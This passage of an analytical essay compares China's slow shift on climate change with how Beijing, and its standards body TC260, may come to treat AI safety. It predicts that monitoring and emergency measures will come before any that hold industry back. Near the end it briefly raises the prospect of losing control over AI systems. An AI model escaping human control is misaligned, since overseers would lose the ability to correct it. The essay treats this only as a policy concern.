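China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding commitments because it needed energy for its growing factories. Some Chinese commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold China back. Chan puts the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China, and reported in 2006 that it was already threatening ecosystems and the food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology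 a core part of its Five-Year Plan. Talk of a conspiracy then died away, though Chan acknowledges that censorship may be part of the reason.

The early debate over climate change closely resembles the one over AI. The suspicion that Americans warn of AI's dangers to keep China behind repeats the conspiracy theory about climate change, which did not last. In 2007 President Hu Jintao said that the economy and people's livelihoods were the "first priority" for developing countries, the same phrase that TC260 now uses for AI innovation.

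Hu said this a year after the national assessment came out, so knowing about the damage did not by itself change China's position. China then built up an industry in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which reduced its dependence on imported oil and gave it something to sell, so its climate policy and growth policy were often the same. Chan answers that energy security can't explain everything, because China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. That is a fair point, but China kept building coal-fired power stations for many years after 2011 and didn't give up much growth, even though its concern was real.

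AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the solar panel. Companies can sell security products and testing, and a reliable agent is worth more than an unreliable one, so some safety work will pay for itself, but delaying the training of a more powerful model would not. The comparison therefore suggests that Beijing will adopt measures that also help Chinese industry, such as monitoring and emergency response, well before it considers any that hold industry back.

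In 2006, officials could point to droughts inside China as evidence of climate change. Loss of control over AI hasn't happened, so nobody can measure it, and most of the incidents that TC260's drafters mention come from tests or from abroad. A serious accident with a Chinese AI agent might persuade officials as the droughts did. But they may need less persuading this time, because the party has always cared about control, whereas it had to learn to care about carbon dioxide. They may also have less time than they had with climate change, when eighteen years passed between the founding of the climate panel and China's national assessment, and another five before clean technology became central to the Five-Year Plan.
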